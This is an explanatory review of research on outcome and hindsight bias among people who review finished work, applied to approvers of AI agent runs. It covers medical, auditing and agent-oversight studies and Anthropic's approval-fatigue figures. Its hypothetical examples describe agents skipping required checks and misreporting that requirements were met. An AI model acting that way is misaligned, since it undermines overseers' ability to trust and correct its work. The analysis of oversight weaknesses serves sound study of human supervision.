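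The evidence for hindsight bias extends far beyond the Gurkhas, so two failures out of three are less worrying than they would otherwise be. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier analysis of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35 if the groups are of equal size. These averages may be somewhat high, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published, and 83 of the 95 studies in the 2004 analysis were published.

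A d of 0.39 is a moderate effect that is easy to miss in a small study, which may partly explain why replications disagree. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that the size of the effect depends on how familiar people are with the task, and that almanac-style general-knowledge questions can produce unusually large effects. The average is therefore a rough guide at best to how far a clean run will lower an approver's estimate of the risk. The difference between 0.39 and 0.77 also doesn't show that hindsight bias is weaker than outcome bias, because the first figure describes estimates of probability and the second describes ratings of a decision, in different studies with different controls.

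### When a biased judgment costs money

Participants in these experiments lost nothing by judging carelessly, but in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment with human principals and agents, punishing cost money. A principal started with $7 and won another $6 if a die showed one of their winning numbers. The principal began with one winning number, and the agent, who had $13, could buy them up to four more at 50 cents each. The principal, who knew how many numbers the agent had bought, could then take up to $4 from the agent, paying 25 cents for each dollar taken. Pairs changed after every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

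When principals also saw the die, a win reduced the punishment by an average of $0.67, and each extra number the agent had bought reduced it by $0.36. A lucky roll therefore reduced the punishment almost as much as buying two more numbers, even though principals knew the agent had no control over the die.

A principal who has just lost $6 may be disappointed, or may resent that the agent is now richer. To test whether such feelings explain the bias, Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 outsiders who had no stake in the die but had to pay from their own money to punish. These independent judges were still biased. A win reduced their punishments by $0.28, compared with $0.20 for each extra number bought. Relative to effort, luck affected their punishments about as much as it affected the principals'.

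In another part of the experiment, 100 people saw a single round and guessed how many numbers that agent bought on average over all 13 rounds. A guess within 0.1 of the truth earned them $1. They guessed 0.16 higher after a win than after a loss, even though they knew what the agent had bought in the round they saw. This effect was small compared with that of the purchase itself, as each number bought raised the guess by 0.46. Still, luck changed people's beliefs about an agent's character even when they were paid for accuracy.

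The human agents seem to have understood this. In some sessions, they could decide whether the principal saw the die before the principal chose a punishment. They revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses, and 64% of the agents were willing to pay 25 cents to reveal a win.

### Does success raise ratings, or does failure lower them?

The bypass replication can't show how much failure lowered ratings and how much success raised them because, as Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge, it didn't include a group that read the case without an ending. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after success and 0.45 after failure. If people who read no ending had rated it 1.7, almost the whole gap would be a penalty for failure, whereas a rating of 0.6 would mean that almost all of it came from success. Participants judged physicians more harshly than patients only when the operation failed,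 which hints at a penalty for failure.

Baron and Hershey's card experiment comes closer to an answer, because students said how willing they were to let a classmate choose before they knew any results. After two wins, 18 of 56 students became more willing and one became less willing. After two losses, 20 of 55 became less willing and five became more willing. On these figures, success raised trust about as much as failure lowered it. But students also gave their first answer before they knew which decks the classmate had chosen, so some of the change could be a reaction to the choices. When students rated the classmate as a decision-maker, most answered "average". Ratings differed most clearly from average after losses, when 11 were below and two were above. After wins, six were above and four were below.

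There is also evidence that failure affects judgments more than success does. *Do Supervisors Reward Observable Luck?*, a 2022 conference paper, found in an experiment that supervisors punished bad luck more than they rewarded good luck, the opposite of what it had predicted. Supervisors did still reward good luck, and they considered it fair to do so.

Brownback and Kuhn's experiment has a true no-outcome control, since some principals had to choose a punishment before they saw the die. Their published regression can be used to compare the average punishment in each condition:

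| Extra numbers the agent bought | Die not yet seen | Principal saw a loss | Principal saw a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.10 | $1.99 | $1.32 |
| 2 | $0.96 | $1.27 | $0.60 |
| 4 | about $0 | $0.55 | about $0 |

For an agent who bought two numbers, close to the average, good and bad luck had nearly equal effects. Compared with principals who had seen no outcome, those who saw a win punished the agent 36 cents less, and those who saw a loss punished the agent 31 cents more. Agents who had done everything they could were punished for bad luck but gained nothing from good luck, because there was no punishment left to reduce. Agents who had done nothing were punished about as much after a loss as when principals had seen no outcome, but about 78 cents less after a win.

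If that pattern is real, it is a problem for the approval of agent work, because success would excuse the worst work most. The evidence for it is thin, though. It depends on punishment falling more steeply with effort when the die was hidden, by $0.57 per number bought instead of $0.36. Brownback and Kuhn's introduction describes punishment as twice as responsive to effort in that case, but the regression shows it to be 58% more responsive, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if there were no real one. The table also assumes that each number bought reduces the punishment by the same amount. Without that assumption, the regression gives punishments for agents who bought nothing of $2.60 with the die unseen, $2.08 after a loss and $1.42 after a win, so the leniency after a win is even larger.

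The sessions in which agents controlled the information gave a similar result. Showing the principal a win reduced the punishment by $0.44 compared with leaving a win hidden, while showing a loss made no significant difference. This comparison is harder to interpret, because a principal who isn't shown the die may suspect a loss. Also, an agent who buys no extra numbers is being stingy within the rules of the game, whereas an AI agent that skips a required check has broken a rule. The game didn't test whether principals would be less forgiving of that.

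## Evidence from professionals who review other people's work

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers with little practice at judging decisions. Many approvers of agent work are experienced engineers, analysts or managers, and people who review work for a living may have learned to judge how it was done separately from how it turned out. Researchers have tested this mainly in medicine and auditing. Doctors review each other's cases after the patient has recovered or died, and audit supervisors rate junior staff who have investigated something odd in a client's accounts. Like approvers, both judge finished work whose result they know.

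### A missed check that did no harm

One medical case closely resembles that of the refund agent that skips its eligibility check. A resident, a doctor in specialist training, sees a patient who is short of breath, assumes pneumonia, and prescribes antibiotics without considering or testing for a blood clot in the lung. In one version of the case the patient recovers, and in the other the patient has a clot and gets worse.

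van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave six cases of this kind to 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam. Each supervisor read three cases that ended well and three that ended badly, and marked the resident from 1 to 10. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. In Dutch education 6 is the lowest pass, so on average the same omission passed when it was harmless and failed when it was not. The supervisors had practiced medicine for an average of 19.5 years and supervised residents for almost eight.

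The supervisors also wrote down what the resident had done well and what to improve. On average, 97% of their points concerned the process, and hardly any mentioned how the case had ended. But for the same text, they made 2.35 critical points per case when it ended in harm and 1.80 when it ended in recovery. They marked the residents again after writing these comments, and their marks did not change. A company that asks approvers to give reasons may therefore get reasons that are all about the process, even where the outcome influenced the verdict.

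A related experiment suggests that a case's ending affects how many faults reviewers find. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2016), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, asked 37 physicians to read eight cases and pick out, from a list, the cognitive biases in the treating doctor's reasoning. The physicians were recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine and had a particular interest in diagnostic error. They reported an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied that the diagnosis was right and 3.45 when it implied that it was wrong. Their agreement on which biases were present was close to chance, ranging from 0 to 0.044 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A checklist of reasoning faults may be a poor safeguard if reviewers tick fewer boxes when the work succeeds.

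Neither study had a no-outcome control, so both gaps could be mostly a penalty for harm.

In the oldest study of this kind, Mitchell and Kalb (1981) had nurses read about poor work by other nurses, such as leaving a bed railing down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. When the result was bad, the nurses thought it had been more probable and held the nurse in the story more responsible.

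Baron and Hershey objected to both measures. A fall is some evidence that the patient was confused or sleeping restlessly, which the nurse at the bedside could have noticed and the reader could not. Readers who gave a higher estimate of the risk after a fall may therefore have been making a sound inference about what the nurse knew. The word "responsible" can also refer to more than the quality of a decision. Mitchell and Kalb had argued that the judged risk did not explain the judged responsibility, because the two were not significantly correlated among nurses who had read the same outcome, but this does not address the objection about the word "responsible".

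The first objection is weaker for AI agents, because an approver who has read a complete trace has seen most of the information the agent had. The second applies fully, because the decision to accept or reject a run mixes how well the agent worked with who should bear the consequences if the work turns out to be wrong.

### Good endings, bad endings and no ending

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists whether the care had been appropriate. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28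 points.

These are big shifts among specialists judging their own field. But every patient in the study was harmed, so the study shows that a worse injury makes care look worse, and doesn't directly test how a success affects reviewers' judgments.

Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* reports a talk in which Cheney described how well pairs of reviewers agreed about these malpractice claims. Agreement was fair to good for permanent injuries, but only slight for temporary ones. Reviewers may have agreed more about permanent injuries simply because they were more likely to condemn care that ended so badly. If so, two approvers who agree about a run may agree because they have both seen the same result, and adding a second approver protects less than it seems to.

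Two studies of emergency care included reviewers who weren't told the outcome. Gupta, Schriger and Tabas (2011), in *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, recruited 587 emergency physicians to rate six written cases in which the quality of care varied widely. Some physicians read the cases without outcomes, and others read them with a mixture of good and bad outcomes. Good outcomes raised the ratings by more than bad outcomes lowered them. The outcome moved ratings of middling care by about one step, for instance from average to good, and had less effect when the care was plainly good or bad.

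Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, translated four of those cases for 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians. Each doctor read each case with a good ending, a bad one or none. For a headache case with excellent care, the ending made no difference. For the other three, the share of doctors who called the care adequate was:

| Case, and quality of care as written | Bad ending | No ending | Good ending | Lift from success (points) | Penalty for failure (points) |
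|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% | 4 | 40 |
| Trauma, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% | 12 | 22 |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% | 16 | 3 |

The chest pain case matters most for someone approving successful agent runs, because three times as many doctors called the poor care adequate when they read that the patient did well as when they weren't told the outcome. Part of the pattern in the table is arithmetic, since a share of 84% has little room to rise and a share of 8% has little room to fall. Odds (the number of doctors who said "adequate" divided by the number who did not) allow for this. A good outcome multiplied the odds of approval by 1.4 for the good care, 1.7 for the below-average care and 3.6 for the poor care. So the worst work still gained the most from success, as it did in Brownback and Kuhn's game, where a win helped human agents more if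 they had done nothing than if they had done everything.

This is some of the most direct evidence on the bold cell of the refund table, but it is weaker than it looks. There was only one case at each level of quality, and the 24% has a confidence interval from 15% to 37%. Plaum and colleagues tested for a difference among all three endings, but did not test the good ending against no ending. With about 60 doctors per version, a gap as large as the one between 8% and 24% would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the ending made no difference. Gupta and colleagues, with three times as many physicians, found that outcomes matter less when care is clearly bad, which suggests the opposite.

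The two studies measured different things, though. An average rating on a 100-point scale can change very little even when a fair number of people change their judgment from inadequate to adequate or back, and an approver who must accept or reject work makes that kind of either-or judgment. Of the doctors who knew the chest pain patient had done well, 76% still called the care inadequate.

To measure hindsight bias, Plaum and colleagues also asked how likely a bad outcome had been. In the chest pain case, doctors who read no ending put the chance at 49%, and those who read the good ending put it at 38%. Taken at face value, a drop that large would make sense if their earlier estimate rested on three or four patients, but these doctors had an average of almost 14 years of clinical experience. In the trauma case, the estimate was almost the same with a good ending (31.5%) as with none (32.1%),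 and in the abdominal pain case it was higher (20.0% against 14.9%). Lower risk estimates therefore can't explain much of the milder verdicts in those two cases.

*A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in focus groups of doctors, who discussed a case based on a real homicide investigation. Before they knew the outcome, the doctors saw grounds for managing the risk assertively and admitting the patient to hospital. Halfway through, the researchers revealed an outcome. Doctors who heard that nothing bad had happened came to see the original plan far more favorably, although their own preferred plan did not change. The preliminary results cover only ten participants, so they can only illustrate the effect.

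Some of the leniency in these studies may be specific to medicine. Doctors know that calling a colleague's care inadequate can lead to a disciplinary hearing or a lawsuit, so they may welcome a reason to be lenient. Rejecting an agent run doesn't threaten anyone's career, so approvers have less reason for leniency. But the doctors had nothing to gain from a favorable verdict, whereas approvers usually want the finished product and have to wait or do more work if they reject it. It is unclear which difference matters more.

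### Does seniority help?

Plaum and colleagues found no sign that years of experience reduced the bias, and *Hindsight bias critically impacts on clinicians assessment of care quality* (Banham-Hall and Stevens, 2019) found that consultants were no less affected than their juniors. The study simulated a case-note review, in which clinicians score a patient's care from the written record. Ninety-three doctors of different grades scored three cases from 1 to 5, and each patient was randomly described as having either recovered fully or died shortly after going home. For a patient with a swollen leg, doctors scored identical care as good after a recovery and poor after a death. For a patient with a headache, the score fell from adequate to poor. Scores for a patient with chest pain showed no such difference.

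The emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's cautions that this study was small, came from a single center and did not make clear how the doctors were recruited. It also notes that every case received the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. The score therefore depended a good deal on which doctor gave it, even when the case and its outcome were the same.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a small group of susceptible reviewers but found no evidence that the bias was concentrated in particular people, so a hospital probably could not avoid it by leaving a few reviewers out.

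These studies leave open whether training helps, because they compared doctors with other doctors and not with laypeople given the same cases. They also measured experience in treating patients rather than in judging how others treat them. Only one of the 191 doctors in the Dutch study had ever served as an expert for a disciplinary committee, so the study couldn't test whether that kind of practice helps. There is reason to doubt that it would, because reviewers almost never find out how they would have judged the same work if it had turned out differently, and so get no correction to learn from. The same is true of engineers who review AI agents' work, however many runs they have approved.

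### Checks that find nothing

Auditing illustrates the opposite case, in which the work was sound but produced no useful result. Professional standards require auditors to be skeptical, which means keeping a questioning mind and following up evidence that doesn't fit. Sometimes the follow-up uncovers a misstatement (an error or fraud in the accounts). Often the evidence has an innocent explanation, and the audit team has spent hours on it and perhaps annoyed the client.

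Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested how supervisors rate a staff member who follows up such an inconsistency. They kept the staff member's judgments and actions the same and varied only whether the investigation found a misstatement. Supervisors gave lower ratings when it found none. Staff who consulted their superiors got better ratings overall, but their ratings were still lower when no misstatement was found. Two of the researchers, Schaefer and Brazel, add in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that this happened even when the evaluator had approved the extra work. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated the effect.

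An approver might well treat an agent the same way. Suppose the agent asks for permission to run a slow check on a database, gets it, and finds nothing wrong. By the end of the run, the approver may notice only that the check took an hour. If the audit results carry over, the approver will rate the agent lower for running the check, despite having agreed to it beforehand.

The problem is worse because most good checks find nothing. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism*, cite a review of 160 sampling tests from 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the tests found no misstatement. Of the auditors in their own experiment, 26% had never detected a material misstatement. Similarly, nine in ten eligibility checks at the refund desk only confirm that the order is eligible, so an approver who reviews runs one at a time will mostly see checks that changed nothing.

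Marshall, Mullis and colleagues question whether supervisors punish skepticism that finds nothing. In a conference paper, they describe two experiments with practicing auditors that separated the skeptical action from its result and from any overrun of the time budget. As in the earlier work, supervisors gave higher ratings to auditors who found a misstatement. But they did not mark down auditors who found none, or penalize them for going over budget. On this account, the gap in ratings comes from rewarding auditors who find a misstatement.

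The disagreement is over how a fruitless check is rated compared with no check at all, which is the comparison that matters to someone deciding whether to investigate. If Brazel and colleagues are right, skipping the check is safer for a junior auditor, whereas if Marshall and colleagues are right, checking does the auditor no harm and sometimes helps. Under either account, the same check earns more credit when it finds something, so an approver who compares two agents by such ratings will favor the one that had more errors to find.

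Some supervisors do give credit for a sound check that finds nothing. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (2025), in *Who Rewards Appropriate Levels of Professional Skepticism*, studied how these supervisors differ from others. According to North Carolina State University's *How to Build a Team of ‘Appropriately Skeptical’ Financial Statement Auditors*, 127 practicing auditors who evaluate junior staff read about a junior who spotted a real warning sign, investigated it properly and found a reasonable explanation. Of the 19 possible influences on the rating that the researchers examined, three stood out. Supervisors rated the junior higher if they tended to suspend judgment until they had the evidence, if others had rewarded them for their own skepticism, and if they had worked in places where juniors and seniors consulted each other freely.

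The survey shows which supervisors value a check that finds nothing, but it doesn't measure outcome bias, because all 127 read the same ending. The results are also only correlations, and supervisors who rate generously may also remember their own bosses as generous. With 19 candidate influences, about one would pass the usual significance test by chance. Still, two of the three influences the survey identified concern the workplace rather than the supervisor's character. An approver whose own manager complains about slow or expensive runs may be quicker to dismiss an agent's checks as waste. Rewarding checks that find nothing isn't a simple fix, because Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also found that a reward can make auditors less skeptical on the next task.

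These ratings affect people and AI agents differently. Brazel and colleagues found that auditors in the field expect the outcome to sway their superiors, which gives them a reason to check less even if no one punishes them. An AI agent has no prospect of promotion to worry about, so the approver's ratings can make it check less only if someone uses them to shape its later work.

### Near-misses and narrow wins

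How people judge one piece of work often determines how much risk they accept in the next. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied this with near-misses, events in which chance helped to avert a failure. They argue that organizations count these events as successes and feel safer afterwards, when they should be alarmed. In their experiments, people gave similar ratings to a project that had escaped failure by luck and one that had simply succeeded.

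Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups data on past failures and also told one of them about near-misses. That group was more willing to accept a risk. Dillon and Tinsley attribute the bolder choices to the risk people felt, as distinct from the risk the statistics implied.

In a near-miss, the system survives but reveals a way it can fail, and people who treat the event as a plain success overlook that failure. Suppose an agent changes a live database without a backup, a command half fails, and a retry happens to repair the damage. An approver who records this as a success may let the agent skip the backup next time too. That decision could do more harm than the original skipped backup, because it covers every later run.

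The parallel is limited because the participants were told about the near-misses, while an agent's trace doesn't label them. The failed command and the lucky retry are two entries among hundreds, and the final report may mention neither. An approver can therefore fail to learn from a near-miss because they never notice it.

Some professions deal with this by deliberately collecting reports of near-misses. Cooper describes an Australian scheme in which anesthetists report any incident that killed or could have killed a patient. In the early analyses, 40% of the reported events had no undesirable outcome. A review that began only after a patient was harmed would have missed all of those events.

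The doctors, auditors and other participants in these experiments judged invented or altered cases and faced no consequences for wrong answers. Professional basketball coaches make real decisions under heavy pressure to get them right, and they see a result every few days. Lefgren and colleagues, in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, compared coaches' decisions after narrow wins and narrow losses, which give almost the same evidence about a team's strategy. Coaches were more likely to change strategy after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, whereas a coach who learned only from the quality of play would be about equally likely to change it after either.

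This evidence from outside the laboratory is valuable because it suggests that high stakes and constant feedback don't remove the tendency. But coaches are judging their own plans, and owners and fans expect them to act after a defeat. A coach might know the strategy was fine and still change it to protect a reputation or a job. The comparison also can't show whether coaches change too much after losing or too little after winning.

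An agent's run can also pass narrowly when it must meet a fixed threshold, such as a test score or a permitted margin of error. Suppose a company accepts data files with an error of up to 2%. One run has an error of 1.9% and another 2.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. If the approver reads only the trace of the run that failed, a fault that both runs share will go unnoticed in every run that narrowly passes.

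## Studies of people checking the work of AI agents

Studies of people checking the work of AI agents are newer than those of doctors and auditors, and they usually concern a different mistake. The refund agent gets a good result despite skipping its eligibility check, whereas in most studies of agents the result is bad but looks good. The researchers count how many people notice, which measures how often people find a flaw but not whether they excuse it.

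### Silent defects in an agent's code

In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers used a coding agent for six short Python programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with an error that made the automated checks fail. The code had to pass those checks before the programmers could hand it in, but the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers could also read and edit the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

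In one task, the code had to add up each member's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the problem, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable records, or 39%. The rate varied from 9 of 12 for the refund defect to 1 of 12 for a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, so it is a poor guide to how often people miss errors in real projects.

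In 34 of the 43 cases where programmers missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked differed more, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. An approver's account of how carefully they checked a run may therefore be more useful for judging the run than their confidence in it, at least when that account is compared with the same person's accounts of other runs.

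Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the code, so we can't conclude that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the missed defects. Programmers also spent more of their time not typing when they fixed a defect (62%) than when they didn't (43%), possibly because they were reading or thinking.

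The researchers also traced how far the programmers got in each task. Their counts show where the 43 misses occurred:

| What the programmer did | Misses |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
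| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it successfully | 4 |

In 39 of the 43 misses, the programmer never knew about the defect. In the other four, the programmer may have tried and failed to fix it, or decided to let it pass. Even if all four were decisions to let it pass, they would account for less than a tenth of the misses. The passing checks seem to have led to misses mainly by giving programmers too little reason to look further.

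Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 other people, and those interviews suggest the same thing. One person said that users of coding agents don't care which commands the agent gives "as long as the end goal is achieved". Another said they read through an agent's work only when something isn't working. In both accounts, whether people examine the process depends on the apparent outcome, although these are recollections from a small group.

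After seeing how their first three solutions turned out, the programmers fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant to the task and they interpreted the results better. The feedback may not explain all of the improvement, since the programmers had also had more practice and some now suspected that the tasks contained traps. Their confidence barely changed, averaging 4.17 on silent-defect tasks in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

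Programmers more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company that picks approvers for their familiarity with agents may be picking for experience that doesn't help them fix such defects.

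The study also provides tentative evidence that a success can undo the caution that a failure produces. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. They also report an overall fix rate of 40% for the 35 silent defects after a visible failure, which is 14 fixes, but the two groups contain only 13. If the missing fix belongs to the group of 11, that group's rate doubles to 18.2%.

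Another reason for doubt is that programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If their extra caution had simply worn off, the rate after a correct task should have returned to about that level, but it fell far below that. A success might make people less careful than they were at first, but six people who happened to be weaker programmers would produce the same pattern.

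### When a reasonable process leads people to accept a wrong answer

An answer that an agent found by searching the web is harder to check than code, which programmers can test by running it. Often the only way to be sure of the answer is to repeat the search. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which a person follows an agent's steps as it uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

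In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Of the 31 attempts that reached an answer, 16 were wrong. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts at it failed. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

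One participant noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. This is a rare example of someone seeing a flaw in an agent's process and letting it pass, but it isn't clear evidence of outcome bias. The participant may have been short of time or simply trusted the agent.

The second study tested three ways to summarize a finished run. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the summaries, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. They could also open the full trace.

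| Summary | What it contained | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification of the answer, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

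Participants judged wrong answers least accurately with the Flowchart, the summary that put the most emphasis on the process. The difference is less certain than the percentages suggest, because each is based on only 23 judgments, of which 9, 12 and 15 were correct. Each summary also had its own questions, and the Flowchart's may have been harder. Participants took longer with the Specification and opened the original trace more often (eight times, against four with the Flowchart and two with the Citation), which might explain some of its advantage.

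Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable or logical. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. This is outcome bias in reverse, since the participants believed a result they hadn't verified because the process looked good.

A sound process usually leads to better answers, so it makes some sense to treat one as evidence that an answer is correct. But participants often judged the overall plan when the mistake was in how the agent had carried out a single step. For example, an agent can sensibly decide to look up a ticket price on a website and then read the wrong line. A summary of the plan won't reveal that mistake.

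Participants also used the process to catch errors, so leaving it out would not have solved the problem either. One correctly rejected an answer after noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the question required. Some participants found the Specification confusing because it separated the evidence from the order of events. Several wanted an overview from which they could go straight to the details.

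In the refund agent's case, both effects could keep an approver from questioning the same run. A summary that lists "looked up the order, read the policy, paid the refund" describes a sensible process and doesn't draw attention to the missing eligibility check. The correct refund then seems to confirm that everything went well. The approver might treat the process and the result as evidence for each other without having examined either. None of the three studies tested this combination.

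For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that connected each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four runs with it and four with a version of the original display. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
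| Confidence when rejecting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface helped people find errors faster but apparently didn't help them find more. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy comes entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the original interface but accepted with the new one.

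With the new interface, participants were more confident when they missed an error, by more than a point on the seven-point scale, and slightly less confident when they accepted a correct answer. An interface that feels better to use could therefore make an approver's confidence a worse guide to whether the work is right.

All these estimates are imprecise. The effect on confidence in missed errors is large (an effect size of 0.85), but its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The effect on the time taken to reject a wrong answer is 0.65, with an interval that includes zero. Many participants searched the web and did the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference between the two displays. People who have dozens of runs to approve would probably do less of this checking.

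Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green mark that looked like an independent check. Participants also tended to verify parts with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

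### Changing course after good and bad results

Approvers also decide what to change before the next run. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied a decision of this kind using a naval battle game. Each of 26 players divided five aircraft between attack and defense over seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many to send out to attack, and another recommended how many to keep for defense. Players could follow the score during a game but learned the final result only after a series of decisions, so it was hard to tell which decision had mattered.

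Each player played six games, and Parakh and Feigh compared their strategies from one game to the next. After a bad result, players who had favored attack changed strategy more often than cautious players did. After a good result, that difference shrank. Players also became more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins, although a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. There was no clear difference between milder wins and milder losses.

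Players often changed the wrong part of their strategy. Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defense, and the best results came from sending out defensive aircraft late and gradually, but the defense adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. After a bad result, many players kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead, which had less effect on the score. Players who had attacked early were more likely to keep doing so after a good result.

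If approvers behave like these players, an agent's bad advice could go uncorrected as long as the results are good. After a failure, approvers would review the work, but they might correct the wrong part or, if several agents were involved, restrict the wrong agent.

The game is weak evidence of outcome bias, however, because the researchers did not assign good and bad results at random. Harder games led to lower scores, and the quality of the advisers changed with the difficulty. Changing a strategy after it loses is also often reasonable. Parakh and Feigh inferred what players blamed from what the players changed, without analyzing the players' explanations. And like the basketball coaches, the players were reacting to the results of their own decisions.

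### Approval rates in deployed products

Participants in laboratory studies know that researchers are watching them. Records of product use show what people do in ordinary work, but seldom why. The most detailed public figures come from the AI company Anthropic and cover its coding agent, Claude Code, which for a long time asked by default for users' approval before running commands or changing files.

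Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than individual commands, but plans also contain more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

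Many users had stopped answering some or all of the agent's permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run practically any code.

To test whether people approve dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study that did not reveal its real purpose. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

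The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The human figure of 13.6% is still informative, but it is probably a better guide to inattentive clicking than to how carefully engineers protect their own systems. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous command earlier, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

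Automatic approval rises with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one user message and the next), versus 5% for users with around ten sessions.

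Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't show that the user was looking for unsafe work. In a sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

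Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users correctly learning how competent the agent is, and some from misplaced confidence that it is careful. The figures can't separate the two. They also can't show how much individual users changed, because people who dislike giving an agent that much freedom may stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. Some users may have wanted automatic approval from the start and taken a while to change the default setting.

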